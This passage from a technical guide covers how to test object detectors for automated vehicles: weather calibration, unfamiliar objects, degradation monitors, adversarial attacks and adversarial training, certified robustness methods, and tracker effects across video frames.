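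The ECE wouldn't have given this warning, since it stayed low at night for the YOLO detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested, even though the detectors missed many more people. The theory also helps little in practice, because the bound on the miss rate loosens in proportion to the statistical distance between the calibration and test conditions, and nobody knows that distance for future weather.

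Setting a separate threshold for each weather condition could help, but the vehicle would have to recognise the weather, and the camera-based estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not isolate fog. A threshold set in light fog may also fail in dense fog. A tester should therefore set the threshold on some days, check it on other days with the same kind of weather, and report both false alarms and misses.

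### How a detector fails on an unfamiliar object

Suppose a detector knows cars, trucks, pedestrians and cyclists, and a mattress is lying in the lane. It can fail in three ways:

| Failure | What happens inside the detector | What the planner receives |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores the mattress | No candidate box fits the mattress | Nothing |
| It treats the mattress as background | A candidate box fits, but every class gets a very low score | Nothing |
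| It gives the mattress a known label | A candidate box fits and gets the label "car" with a confidence of 0.9 | A car that isn't there |

The planner can't distinguish a mattress that the detector ignored from one it treated as background, but a tester can by looking at the candidate boxes before the software applies the confidence threshold. The difference matters for the repair, because a lower threshold or an added "unknown" class might recover an existing candidate box, but not one that the detector never generated. Training encourages the background error because annotators mark only the classes on their list. Any mattress in the training images therefore counts as background, and the detector learns to give boxes on it a low score.

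The wrong label may be the least dangerous of the three, because a vehicle will probably brake for a "car" in its lane. But the prediction module may forecast that the car will drive away, and the high confidence does not signal a need to switch to a fallback mode.

Most methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs come from classification and produce one score per image, which doesn't suit street scenes. A box of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 0.1% of a full-HD image, so a mattress of that size may barely affect the score. Even if the score rises, the planner can't use it to determine whether the unfamiliar object is in the lane or in a shop window. The location matters because a vehicle that stopped for every image containing something unfamiliar would hardly move.

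Applying the score to each box is better, but the test then leaves out every object without a box. Suppose a detector puts boxes on 20 of 100 unfamiliar objects and gives all 20 boxes low certainty. Its separability on those boxes could be perfect even though it missed the other 80 objects.

### Scoring open-set and open-vocabulary detectors

An open-set detector can label a box "unknown". To test one, the tester annotates objects outside the known classes as well and usually reports three numbers:

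- Unknown recall is the share of unfamiliar objects that the detector finds and labels "unknown".
- Absolute open-set error is the number of unfamiliar objects that get a known label.
- Wilderness impact measures how much these wrong labels lower the precision on known classes:

$$\text{WI} = \frac{P_\text{known}}{P_\text{known+unknown}} - 1$$

Here $P_\text{known}$ is the precision without the unfamiliar objects, and $P_\text{known+unknown}$ is the precision with them. Suppose a detector makes 900 correct detections of known objects and 100 false detections. Among 100 unfamiliar objects, it labels 40 "unknown", assigns 25 to known classes and returns no box for 35. Unknown recall is 40%, and the absolute open-set error is 25. Precision falls from 0.90 to 900/1,025, or about 0.88, so the wilderness impact is 0.025.

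None of the three numbers directly counts the 35 objects without a box, which are probably the most dangerous ones. A detector could reduce its open-set error to zero by returning nothing. The tester should therefore report all the outcomes (40, 25 and 35 in the example) and, where possible, split the last group into objects the detector ignored and objects it treated as background.

Precision on unknown objects is much harder to measure than recall, because nobody can annotate every object of unknown class in a street. A detection of an unannotated bin may count as a false alarm even though the bin is real. One workaround is to annotate everything within a limited area, such as the vehicle's lane, and count false alarms only there.

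Open-vocabulary detectors take class names as text, so a user can search for "mattress" without retraining the detector. Researchers usually score them with average precision, separately for base classes, which had annotated boxes in training, and novel classes, which did not. A high score on novel classes shows that the detector can find an object that someone has named, but it is little evidence that the detector can find one that nobody thought to name, which is the usual problem on the road. The pretraining text and images may also have included many mattresses, so a novel class isn't always unfamiliar to the detector. A vehicle test should fix the list of names in advance and include objects that aren't on it.

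A dataset with unusual objects doesn't by itself test how a detector reacts to them. CODA was built around rare road situations, but Ries and colleagues scored only the eight classes it shares with BDD. Their results therefore don't show how the detector reacts to anything outside those classes.

### Recognising degraded images

One score per image makes more sense when the whole image has changed, as in fog or when the lens is out of focus. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) developed a monitor for such cases in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*. They argue that ordinary scores for unfamiliar inputs may flag a sharp picture of a new place and pass a blurred picture of a familiar one.

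The monitor is a small network attached to features from a detector's backbone. It learns in these steps:

1. The software takes two different clean images and applies the same sequence of degradations to both, such as blur followed by compression.
2. Training moves their representations closer together, and moves images with different degradations further apart. The network thus learns to sort images by damage instead of by content.
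3. The software averages the representations of clean images into a reference point $\mu$.

For a new image with representation $z$, the degradation score is its distance from the reference:

$$S_\text{deg} = 1 - z \cdot \mu$$

Both vectors have length 1, so the score is 0 if they point in the same direction. An alarm goes off when the score exceeds a threshold that the manufacturer sets using clean images. The method needs no examples of detector failures and doesn't change the detector.

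Becker and colleagues tested how well the score separates clean COCO images from copies with a mixture of corruptions, which differed from the degradations used in training. The table gives the separability in percent, where 50 is chance:

| Signal | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation score, YOLOv10-m backbone | 88.6 | 97.1 |
| Classifier trained to tell clean images from degraded ones | 85.4 | 90.2 |
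| BRISQUE, a standard image-quality score | 74.7 | 82.5 |
| Activation histograms, a general method for unfamiliar inputs | 64.4 | 86.2 |
| Confidence of a RetinaNet detector's top three detections | 52.9 | 77.7 |

The detector's own confidence was close to useless at severity 1, which is strong evidence against relying on it to notice mild degradation. The new score did clearly better, but the simple classifier came close to it at severity 1, so much of the new score's advantage over the other signals seems to come just from training on degraded images.

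Separability varied widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. At severity 1, it was above 99 for Gaussian noise but only about 55 for spatter, which imitates splashes on the lens. Separability was also lower in real weather, ranging from 64 to 97 for heavy rain, heavy snow and dense fog in three driving datasets. In light snow it was 51, no better than guessing, but it rose to 81 when Becker and colleagues added simulated weather to the training.

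An image can look degraded without causing detection errors, so Becker and colleagues compared separability with YOLOv10-m's loss of mAP for 24 degradations at five severities. The rank correlation was 0.85, so degradations that were easier to recognise generally caused larger losses. The linear correlation was only 0.41, so a manufacturer can't use the score to determine how much worse detection has become. The score also isn't meant to respond to unfamiliar objects, such as a mattress, in a sharp image.

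Separability doesn't measure how often the alarm would interrupt a drive either. At 10 frames per second, a threshold that flags 1% of clean frames would raise a false alarm every 10 seconds on average. The monitor checks each frame separately, so the vehicle would need a rule for combining the alarms over time.

*Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) uses a risk-coverage curve to test whether such a monitor is useful. The tester varies the alarm threshold and plots the error rate on the accepted images against the share of images accepted. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the pedestrians in a test set, and the monitor accepts 85% of the images. If the detector finds 90% of the pedestrians in the accepted images, the monitor is rejecting images on which the detector performs worse. If it still finds only 80%, the alarms interrupt the drive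 without making detection more reliable.

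## Testing the worst case: adversarial inputs and mathematical guarantees

An attacker can study a particular detector and choose the change to the image that harms it most, whereas fog doesn't depend on the detector's weaknesses. An attack can make the detector miss a pedestrian, report one that isn't there, assign one to the wrong class or misplace the bounding box, so the tester first has to decide which of these errors to look for.

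### Choosing a goal for the attack

Attacks exploit the loss, the number that measures how wrong a network's output is. Training makes the loss small, and an attack searches for a small change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that makes it large again. A typical detector's loss has three parts:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \bigl[\mathcal{L}_\text{cls}(x+\delta) + \mathcal{L}_\text{loc}(x+\delta) + \mathcal{L}_\text{obj}(x+\delta)\bigr]$$

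$\mathcal{L}_\text{cls}$ covers the labels and $\mathcal{L}_\text{loc}$ the box coordinates. $\mathcal{L}_\text{obj}$ covers objectness, the detector's estimate of whether a candidate box contains any object at all. As with classifiers, $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes. An attacker can use one part of the loss and ignore the others:

| Goal | How the attack achieves it | What the tester should count |
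|---|---|---|
| Make an object vanish | Lowers the objectness of every candidate box on it | Objects found in the clean image but missed in the attacked one |
| Invent objects | Raises objectness on empty road, or shrinks boxes so that non-maximum suppression keeps them all | False detections per image, and processing time |
| Change a label | Raises the score of another class | Label accuracy among the located objects |
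| Move a box | Raises the confidence of a badly placed candidate above that of a good one | IoU of the matched boxes |

Maximising the detector's total loss is a poor test for a vehicle, because it sums the loss over all objects. An attack can reach a high total by corrupting the predicted bounding boxes of ten parked cars while the pedestrian in front of the vehicle is still detected. It is better to attack one important object at a time.

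The tester can then combine the results for each object, as robust accuracy does for each image in classification. Suppose a test set contains 100 pedestrians. The detector still correctly detects 60 of them under a vanishing attack, 55 under a relabelling attack, and 40 in both cases. Robust recall is then at most 40%.

### Four attacks on seven detectors

Published attack results are hard to compare because papers define success differently. One relabelling attack, EBAD, succeeds if a box with the wrong label overlaps the object with an IoU above 0.3, while the evaluation of one vanishing attack uses 0.5 and a confidence threshold that varies between detectors. Winter and colleagues therefore ran four attacks under the same conditions, using seven detectors trained on COCO, the everyday photographs of the VOC2007 test set, and an IoU threshold of 0.5.

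EBAD and CAA change the labels the detector assigns to objects, and CAA also exploits which objects usually appear together. OSFD distorts the features inside the network without aiming at a particular error. PhantomSponges adds the same fixed pattern to every image to make the detector report objects that aren't there and slow it down. No recent whole-image vanishing attack had available code, so the benchmark doesn't cover attacks that make objects vanish, probably the most dangerous goal on a road.

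The attacks also differ in how strongly they change an image. The table uses pixel values from 0 to 255. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and a higher LPIPS means a more visible change:

| Attack and its strength setting | Largest change to a pixel value | L2 distance | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.11 |
| EBAD, 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.40 |
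| EBAD, 50 | 50 | 20,282 | 0.62 |
| CAA, 10 | 44 | 4,797 | 0.13 |
| CAA, 30 | 56 | 9,464 | 0.31 |
| OSFD, generated on YOLOv3 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.20 |
| PhantomSponges | 90 | 9,746 | 0.23 |

A setting of 10 limits the total change in EBAD but only the change per step in CAA, so the maximum total change in CAA is more than four times as large. Winter and colleagues prefer LPIPS to the largest pixel change as a measure, and report that changes are hard to see below an LPIPS of about 0.2 and obvious above 0.3.

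Winter and colleagues cite OSFD as their best example, since it has the smallest maximum change but a higher LPIPS than EBAD at 10. That comparison is unreliable because they measured OSFD's L2 distance and LPIPS after resizing the attacked images to their original dimensions, which itself altered the pixels. The resizing explains why OSFD's L2 distance is 8,256, when changing all 562,500 colour values in a 500 by 375 pixel VOC photograph by 7 would give only 5,250.

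The next table shows how much of its clean mAP each detector lost, in percent. CAA and EBAD are at setting 30:

| Detector (backbone) | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD, for YOLOv3 | OSFD, on YOLOv3 | OSFD, on Mask R-CNN | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 75.8 | 92 | 75 | 91 | 67 | 16 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 79.3 | 96 | 73 | 91 | 90 | 17 |
| FCOS (ResNet-50) | 78.9 | 41 | 39 | 93 | 89 | 19 |
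| DETR (ResNet-50) | 80.3 | 55 | 54 | 90 | 90 | 18 |
| Mask R-CNN (Swin-T) | 86.9 | 16 | 17 | 86 | 99 | 11 |
| YOLOX (CSPNet) | 87.5 | 11 | 12 | 84 | 76 | 19 |
| DINO (Swin-L) | 89.6 | 4 | 5 | 27 | 40 | 2 |

The CAA and EBAD perturbations were built with access to YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. They damaged those two detectors the most and the other five much less. OSFD transferred far better, but it took 44 seconds per image, or about 61 hours for a test set of 5,000 images.

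Winter and colleagues conclude from these results that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors, but the table supports a narrower claim. DETR, which is built on a transformer, lost 90% of its mAP to OSFD, and Mask R-CNN with a Swin transformer backbone lost 86%. Only DINO held up well, and its loss grew from 27% to 40% when OSFD used that Mask R-CNN, whose backbone belongs to the same family as DINO's. None of the attacks had access to DINO itself, so its good scores are evidence that it resists attacks developed on other models, but little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who has a copy of it.

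PhantomSponges looks harmless when measured by mAP because mAP barely changes with low-confidence false detections and doesn't measure delay. Someone testing a vehicle would have to report false detections at the operating threshold and the processing time per frame.

### Training on attacked images

The most common defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. Winter and colleagues retrained YOLOv3 on different sets of attacked images and measured its mAP again:

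| Retrained on | Clean | CAA, 30 | EBAD, 50 | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA, 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD, 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD at 50 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

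The mixture did almost as well as OSFD alone against OSFD and 11 points better against EBAD. Attacks with different goals seem to complement each other. Faster R-CNN showed a similar pattern. Its score against EBAD at 50 was 62.1 with the mixture and 51.5 with OSFD alone, although the mixture did slightly worse against OSFD (65.8 compared with 67.4).

Mixing clean images into the training set helped less. When only a quarter of the training images were attacked with CAA, YOLOv3 scored 2.0 points higher on clean images than with a fully attacked set, but its mAP against OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0. Winter and colleagues therefore recommend attacking every training image. A vehicle manufacturer might decide otherwise, because nearly all driving takes place without an attacker. The mixture lowered YOLOv3's score on clean images by 2.8 points and Faster R-CNN's by 5.0, and this loss would affect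 every trip.

The defended scores may also be too optimistic. The YOLOv3 retrained on EBAD at 50 scored 68.7 on clean images but 70.0 on images attacked with EBAD at 10. An attack built against that detector should lower its score. Winter and colleagues don't state whether they regenerated the test attacks after retraining. If they didn't, the table shows only that the retrained detectors resist attacks built against the original YOLOv3, and an attacker who targets the retrained detectors could do more damage.

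### How a weak attack flatters a detector

Two examples from the same benchmark show how much a weak attack can overstate a detector's robustness.

TOG, an older attack, lowered the mAP of the YOLOv3 implementation it came with from 78.7 to 1.9. The same attacked images lowered the mAP of a different YOLOv3 implementation only from 75.8 to 59.5. A tester who downloaded these images would conclude that the second detector was fairly robust, when the images had been made for another network.

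AFOG, which attacks DETR directly, cut the detector's mAP to 13.2. After resizing the attacked images to their original dimensions, Winter and colleagues measured an mAP of 66.6. The attack had not accounted for resizing, so this result does not establish resizing as a defence. An attacker who knows that the vehicle resizes its camera images can include that step in the search for a perturbation. Attackers can also account for JPEG compression and for networks that clean an image before detection. If a defence blocks the calculation that guides an attack, the attacker can often use an approximation instead.

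Some checks catch most weak attacks:

1. Run the attack on the complete system, including resizing, compression, non-maximum suppression and any defence.
2. Generate it again after every change to the detector.
3. Increase the number of steps and random starting points until the score stops falling.
4. Raise the limit on the perturbation. The score should fall steadily and end near zero, because an attacker who may change every pixel freely can erase the whole scene.
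5. Try attacks from other detectors too. If a borrowed attack does more harm than the direct one, the direct one isn't working properly.

Even an attack that passes all five checks can miss the worst perturbation. Ruling out that possibility takes a proof.

### Randomized smoothing, and why box coordinates break it

For large classifiers, such a proof usually comes from randomized smoothing, the majority vote over many noisy copies of an image. A small perturbation moves the centre of this cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the vote can't change much. *Position* (2025) gives the largest perturbation that provably leaves the winner in place:

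$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $r$ is an L2 distance, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are cautious estimates of the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If $\sigma = 0.25$ and the winner has 92.5% of the votes and the runner-up 7.5%, then $r = 0.125 \times (1.44 + 1.44) = 0.36$. The guarantee applies to the vote, not the original network, so a system that relies on it has to run the vote on every image.

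Box coordinates are numbers, so they cannot be combined by majority vote, and Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Detection as Regression* why averaging them also does badly. If half of the noisy copies produce a box on a pedestrian at the left of the image and the other half produce one on a cyclist at the right, the average box lies on the empty road between them.

The guarantee for an average is also very weak, because it has to allow for the whole range of possible values. Take an image 416 pixels wide and a box edge whose average position is in the middle, at 208. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a perturbation limit of 0.36, the formula for averages only guarantees that the edge stays between

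$$416 \times \Phi(-1.44) \approx 31 \quad\text{and}\quad 416 \times \Phi(1.44) \approx 385$$

This holds even if all the noisy copies put the edge at exactly 208. Such a guarantee is useless for locating a car.

### Median smoothing step by step

Chiang and colleagues replace the average with the median, which a few extreme values hardly affect. Their method needs no retraining and treats the whole detector, including non-maximum suppression, as one function:

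1. Make 2,000 copies of the image and add random noise to each.
2. Remove most of the noise again with a denoising network, because the detector never learned to handle it.
3. Run the detector on every copy.
4. Arrange each list of boxes so that the same position in every list refers to the same object, as far as possible.
5. Take the median of each coordinate over the 2,000 lists. These medians are the smoothed detector's output.
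6. Use percentiles of the same values to find how far each coordinate could move.
7. Compute the worst IoU with the annotated object that these limits allow.

Step 4 deals with the order of the detected boxes, a problem that classifiers don't have. If the detector returns "car, pedestrian" for one copy and "pedestrian, car" for another, the median of the first entries mixes two objects. Sorting the boxes by location helps, but if the detector misses the first box in one copy, all the later ones move up a place. The method therefore divides the boxes into bins, by label and by their position in a three-by-three grid, and sorts them within each bin. If the detector misses a dog, the entries for cars then stay in place. The method fills lists that are too short with infinite values at the end.

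Step 6 provides the guarantee. A perturbation of at most $\epsilon = 0.36$ shifts the centre of the noise by at most $0.36/0.25 = 1.44$ standard deviations. The new median therefore has to lie between two percentiles of the old values:

$$\underline{p} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.5) - \frac{0.36}{0.25}\right) = \Phi(-1.44) \approx 0.075 \qquad \overline{p} = \Phi(1.44) \approx 0.925$$

With 2,000 copies, these would be about the 150th and 1,850th values in order of size. But 2,000 copies are only a sample, and Chiang and colleagues want each bound to hold with 99.999% confidence, so the method has to use values further out, roughly the 100th and 1,900th.

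Suppose an annotated car spans 100 to 200 pixels in both directions, the smoothed box matches it exactly, and the percentiles allow each edge to move by 10 pixels either way. The worst case is always one of the 16 boxes formed by combining the two extreme values of each of the four coordinates. Here it is the smallest box, which spans 110 to 190 pixels in both directions and has an IoU of 6,400/10,000, or 0.64. At a threshold of 0.5, the detection is certified, provided that the label is the same at both percentiles. If the car were 50 by 50 pixels, the same edge movements could shrink the box to 30 by 30 pixels. The IoU would then fall to 0.36, and the detection would not be certified.

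The infinite values make the test even stricter. If the detector misses an object in more than about 7.5% of the noisy copies, the upper percentile can be infinite, in which case no bound exists.

On COCO, the results at an IoU threshold of 0.5 were:

| Detector | Original AP | AP after smoothing | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
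| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

Certified AP is a lower bound on the AP under any attack within the limit. Its recall is based on the certified detections, and its precision is the number of those detections divided by the largest number of boxes an attack could produce. In a separate comparison on YOLOv3, removing the denoiser reduced certified AP from 4.18% to 0.44%, and removing the bins reduced it to 1.24%.

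Smoothing thus lowered YOLOv3's AP on clean images by a third, and only a very small part of the remaining AP was guaranteed. The guarantee may greatly understate the smoothed detector's robustness, since an attack on it lowered recall by only 1.1%. But that attack took just 20 steps and estimated its direction from five noisy copies at a time, so a stronger attack could have lowered recall further.

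The method also needs 2,000 detector runs per image, so at 10 milliseconds a run, a single frame takes 20 seconds. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) names slowness as the main weakness of randomized smoothing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times as fast, but for classifiers. Even if the gain carried over to detectors, a frame would still take about two seconds. *LipSSD* (2026) still describes certified detection as difficult to deploy where response time is critical, and instead limits how sharply the outputs of parts of a detector can change when the input changes. This is meant to improve resistance to attacks in practice but doesn't certify the detector.

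### Exact bounds on the overlap

Another approach uses verification software instead of random noise. The software follows a whole range of images through the network, layer by layer, and computes an interval that is certain to contain each output. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe et al., 2024) applies this to a network that locates a runway for a landing aircraft. The software returns an interval for each of the four coordinates of the runway's bounding box, and the remaining problem is to turn these intervals into a bound on the IoU.

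The simple way is to bound each part of the IoU formula separately. In the example of the car, the intersection is at least 80 × 80 = 6,400 pixels and the predicted box at most 120 × 120 = 14,400. The lower bound on the IoU is then

$$\frac{6{,}400}{10{,}000 + 14{,}400 - 6{,}400} \approx 0.36$$

The true minimum is 0.64. The simple bound is too low because it assumes a box that is as small and as large as possible at the same time. Cohen and colleagues show that the IoU always rises as a coordinate moves towards its correct value, so the minimum occurs when each coordinate is at one end of its interval. The exact bound is therefore the lowest IoU among the same 16 boxes that Chiang and colleagues check.

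This makes a large difference. The table shows the share of runway boxes with a proven IoU of at least 0.5 when every pixel value may change independently by the given amount:

| Largest change per pixel value | Simple bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| 0.0008 | 0.0% | 27.8% |

Both columns describe the same network, so someone who used the simple bound would have blamed the network for a weakness of the proof.

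The limits are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for such networks, 0.0008 is a fifth of the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, so no other 8-bit image lies within that limit. The proofs cover larger changes when brightness shifts uniformly. In that case, 66.7% of the boxes kept their guarantee at 0.008, which is about two steps and still much less than the effect of a passing cloud.

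The networks were also small, with a few layers, input images of at most 256 by 256 pixels, and a single output box. Cohen and colleagues leave non-maximum suppression and detectors such as YOLO to future work. Street scenes need both, along with a proof that no object disappears from the list of detections. Even in the runway task, the network became unstable when the aircraft was far away, and distant pedestrians would probably cause the same problem.

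### Certifying detection against patches

A person who wants to fool a passing vehicle can hardly change every pixel in its camera, but can stick a printed pattern on a wall or a jacket. Such a patch may alter its pixels as much as it likes within a small area. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, certify detectors against a patch that hides objects:

1. Draw 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image.
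2. For each line, black out one side of the image and run the detector on the other, then swap the sides. This gives 120 masked images.
3. Run the detector on the full image as well.
4. Discard boxes from the masked images that mostly lie inside a box of the same class from the full image, merge the remaining duplicates, and add them to the output.

Some of the masks completely cover a single small patch, wherever it is. With those masks, the detector processes only clean pixels, so the attacker cannot influence the result. If part of the pedestrian is still visible in those pixels, the detector can find the pedestrian.

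To certify a pedestrian, the tester goes through every possible position of the patch and looks for a mask that covers it and still yields a good box. The box also has to survive step 4, where the attacker could plant a large false box to absorb it. Let $b_m$ be the box from the masked image and $b_{gt}$ the annotated one. If step 4 discards a box when more than a share $\tau$ of it lies inside another, the final output is certain to cover more than this share of the pedestrian:

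$$\frac{\tau\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b_{gt}|}{|b_{gt}|}$$

With the standard $\tau$ of 0.6, a box that covers half the pedestrian and nothing else guarantees a coverage of 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%.

Xiang and colleagues tested a square patch covering 1% of the image. The last three columns give certified recall, the share of annotated objects that no such patch can hide, depending on where the attacker may place it:

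| Test set and detector | AP50 before and after | Far from the object | Near the object | On the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 94.3 → 92.9 | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC, Mask R-CNN with Swin | 93.9 → 92.6 | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| COCO, YOLOR | 70.3 → 69.3 | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO, Mask R-CNN with Swin | 69.6 → 68.9 | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

These numbers are far better than those for median smoothing, though ObjectSeeker loses about one point of AP on clean images. They are also two to six times those of DetectorGuard, an earlier defence against the same attack, when neither method has to certify the label. The certificates for ObjectSeeker and median smoothing cover different attacks, so the gap between them reflects the difficulty of the two problems more than the quality of the methods. With eight graphics processors and some optimisation, ObjectSeeker took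 40 milliseconds per image, a speed that is feasible for a vehicle.

The definition of success is loose, since an object counts as certified if any output box of the right class touches it, even a box around the whole image. Such a box might make the vehicle brake, but the planner couldn't use it to locate the pedestrian. A variant that guarantees an IoU above 0.5 works only for patches far from the object. Under this stricter requirement, certified recall fell from 58.9% to 48.3% for YOLOR on VOC, and from 68.0% to 34.9% for Mask R-CNN.

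In COCO, 47.2% of the objects are smaller than the patch, so it can cover them entirely. In a full-HD street image, a square covering 1% of the area measures 144 by 144 pixels, which is larger than most distant pedestrians. The guarantee assumes a single patch. With two patches of half the size, certified recall on 200 VOC images was 51.7% for patches far from the object and 5.1% for patches on it. The guarantee covers only attacks that hide objects, so an attacker could still use a patch to make the detector report a pedestrian who isn't there, causing the vehicle to stop.

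### What a limit on pixel changes says about the road

A certificate for small disturbances does not prove that a detector will cope with light fog. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit of 0.36 in median smoothing allows a change of one 8-bit step in about 8,400 of the 519,168 colour values of a 416 by 416 image. Making the whole image brighter by one step produces a change about eight times the limit, and the weakest attack that Winter and colleagues tested is 46 times the limit.

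Fog changes an image much more. The thinnest fog in Foggy Cityscapes, with a visibility of about 600 metres, leaves 78% of the contrast at 50 metres and replaces the rest with its own brightness. For example, a grey value of 0.3 becomes 0.41 behind fog of brightness 0.8. If the whole scene were 50 metres away, the L2 distance between the clear and foggy images would be about 79, or 220 times the limit.

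Better methods can't close this gap, because L2 distance doesn't separate fog from changes that remove an object. Painting over a distant pedestrian of 20 by 50 pixels in the colour of the road, changing each colour value by 0.3, produces an L2 distance of only about 16. Any limit large enough to include the light fog would therefore also include images from which the pedestrian has been erased, and no detector could find the pedestrian in those. A failed certificate also doesn't show that the detector would fail in bad weather, since the perturbation that prevents the proof may be a pattern that never occurs on a road.

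A certificate can be more relevant to driving if it covers a range of changes that occur on the road. Changes in brightness and contrast, which Cohen and colleagues also tested, are simple examples. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies systems that combine several sensors against physically meaningful changes. It splits the range of a change into small intervals, computes a lower bound on the IoU for each, and keeps the lowest. A tester could in principle treat fog density in the same way, from clear air to a visibility of 600 metres. The proof would then cover every density in that range, but only for the formula that generates the fog, so the manufacturer would still have to compare that formula with real fog.

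## Testing over video instead of single frames

The tests so far score one image at a time, but a vehicle's camera may deliver 30 images a second. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame and finds the same person in the next, the planner is probably unaffected, because other software fills in the missing detection. If the detector misses the pedestrian for a whole second, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres without detecting them. A detector with many short gaps can get the same per-frame score as one with a few long gaps.

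*The missing link* (2021), which explains how to argue that a perception component is safe, addresses the mismatch between hazards, which come from sequences of errors, and detectors, which work frame by frame. The safety argument therefore needs a formula that connects errors in single frames to sequences of errors.

### What a tracker does with the detections

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe the usual design of a tracker, the software that links detections into tracks. It repeats these steps for every frame:

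1. Predict where each tracked object should be now, from its last position and speed.
2. Match the new detections to the predictions by their overlap.
3. Correct the position and speed of every matched track. A Kalman filter usually does this by weighing the prediction against the new box.
4. Start a tentative track for each unmatched detection, and confirm it after enough detections.
5. Continue unmatched tracks on predictions alone, and delete them after too many misses.

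Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation to confirm an object after 0.2 seconds and delete it after 2 seconds, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second.

The confirmation rule removes brief false alarms but delays the response to every real object. *Provident Vehicle Detection at Night for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2021) tests a system that detects oncoming cars from the light they cast ahead. The system's tracker added an average delay of 0.5 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres.

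The deletion rule hides short gaps but can keep a pedestrian in the output for 2 seconds after they have gone. Designers choose very different limits on missed frames. *Albireo* (2026), a video detection system for small computers, bridges at most two missed frames in a row. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

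The same number of misses can therefore have very different effects. In the next table, a pedestrian is visible for 20 frames, and three detectors each find the person in ten of them. The tracker confirms an object after three detections in a row and deletes it after five misses in a row:

| Frames with a detection | Recall per frame | Delay before first detection | Longest gap | Frames with a confirmed track |
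|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every other frame, from the first | 50% | 0 frames | 1 frame | None |
| The first ten | 50% | 0 frames | 10 frames | 3 to 14 |
| The last ten | 50% | 10 frames | 10 frames | 13 to 20 |

If the confidences are equal, average precision is the same for all three. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) criticise average precision for this reason in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*. The detector that flickers has the shortest gaps, but this tracker never confirms the pedestrian. A rule requiring three detections in any five frames would confirm the pedestrian at frame 5. Testers should therefore record both detector and tracker output, and repeat the test whenever the tracker's settings change.

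### Why the miss rate doesn't determine the risk of a long gap

Take a detector that misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. The chance that it misses the person in ten particular frames in a row, a third of a second at 30 frames per second, depends on how the misses are related:

| Relation between misses | Calculation | Chance of ten misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | $0.1^{10}$ | 1 in 10 billion |
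| Another miss follows a miss with probability 0.8 | $0.1 \times 0.8^9$ | 1.3% |
| Fully correlated | $0.1$ | 10% |

The middle row is a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends only on whether the detector missed the object in the previous frame. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses such chains to make objects disappear in driving simulations. The long-run miss rate and the average gap length determine the chain. Here the average gap lasts $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ frames, and a detected pedestrian has a 2.2% chance of being missed in the next frame.

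The 1.3% applies to ten frames chosen in advance. Over 10 seconds of driving, or 300 frames, about six gaps begin, and 13% of them last at least ten frames, so the expected number of such gaps is 0.8. If the misses were independent, a gap that long would occur about once in 12 years of continuous video.

Real misses are strongly correlated across frames. Motro and Ghosh (2019) explain in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* that detection depends mostly on properties of the object and its surroundings, which change little between frames. A car that is too distant and dark to detect now will probably still be distant and dark a moment later.

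Treating misses in successive frames as independent can also make a tracker discard real objects. In a driving video from the KITTI dataset, a detector misses a distant car for three frames. Motro and Ghosh calculate the probability that the car exists after these misses, assuming that the tracker was 99.9% certain of it beforehand and that the detector misses 5% of objects. The probability falls to 11% if misses are independent, but only to 87.5% if they tend to persist. *Model-based Multi-object Visual Tracking* (2025) still describes a constant detection probability as a common simplification.

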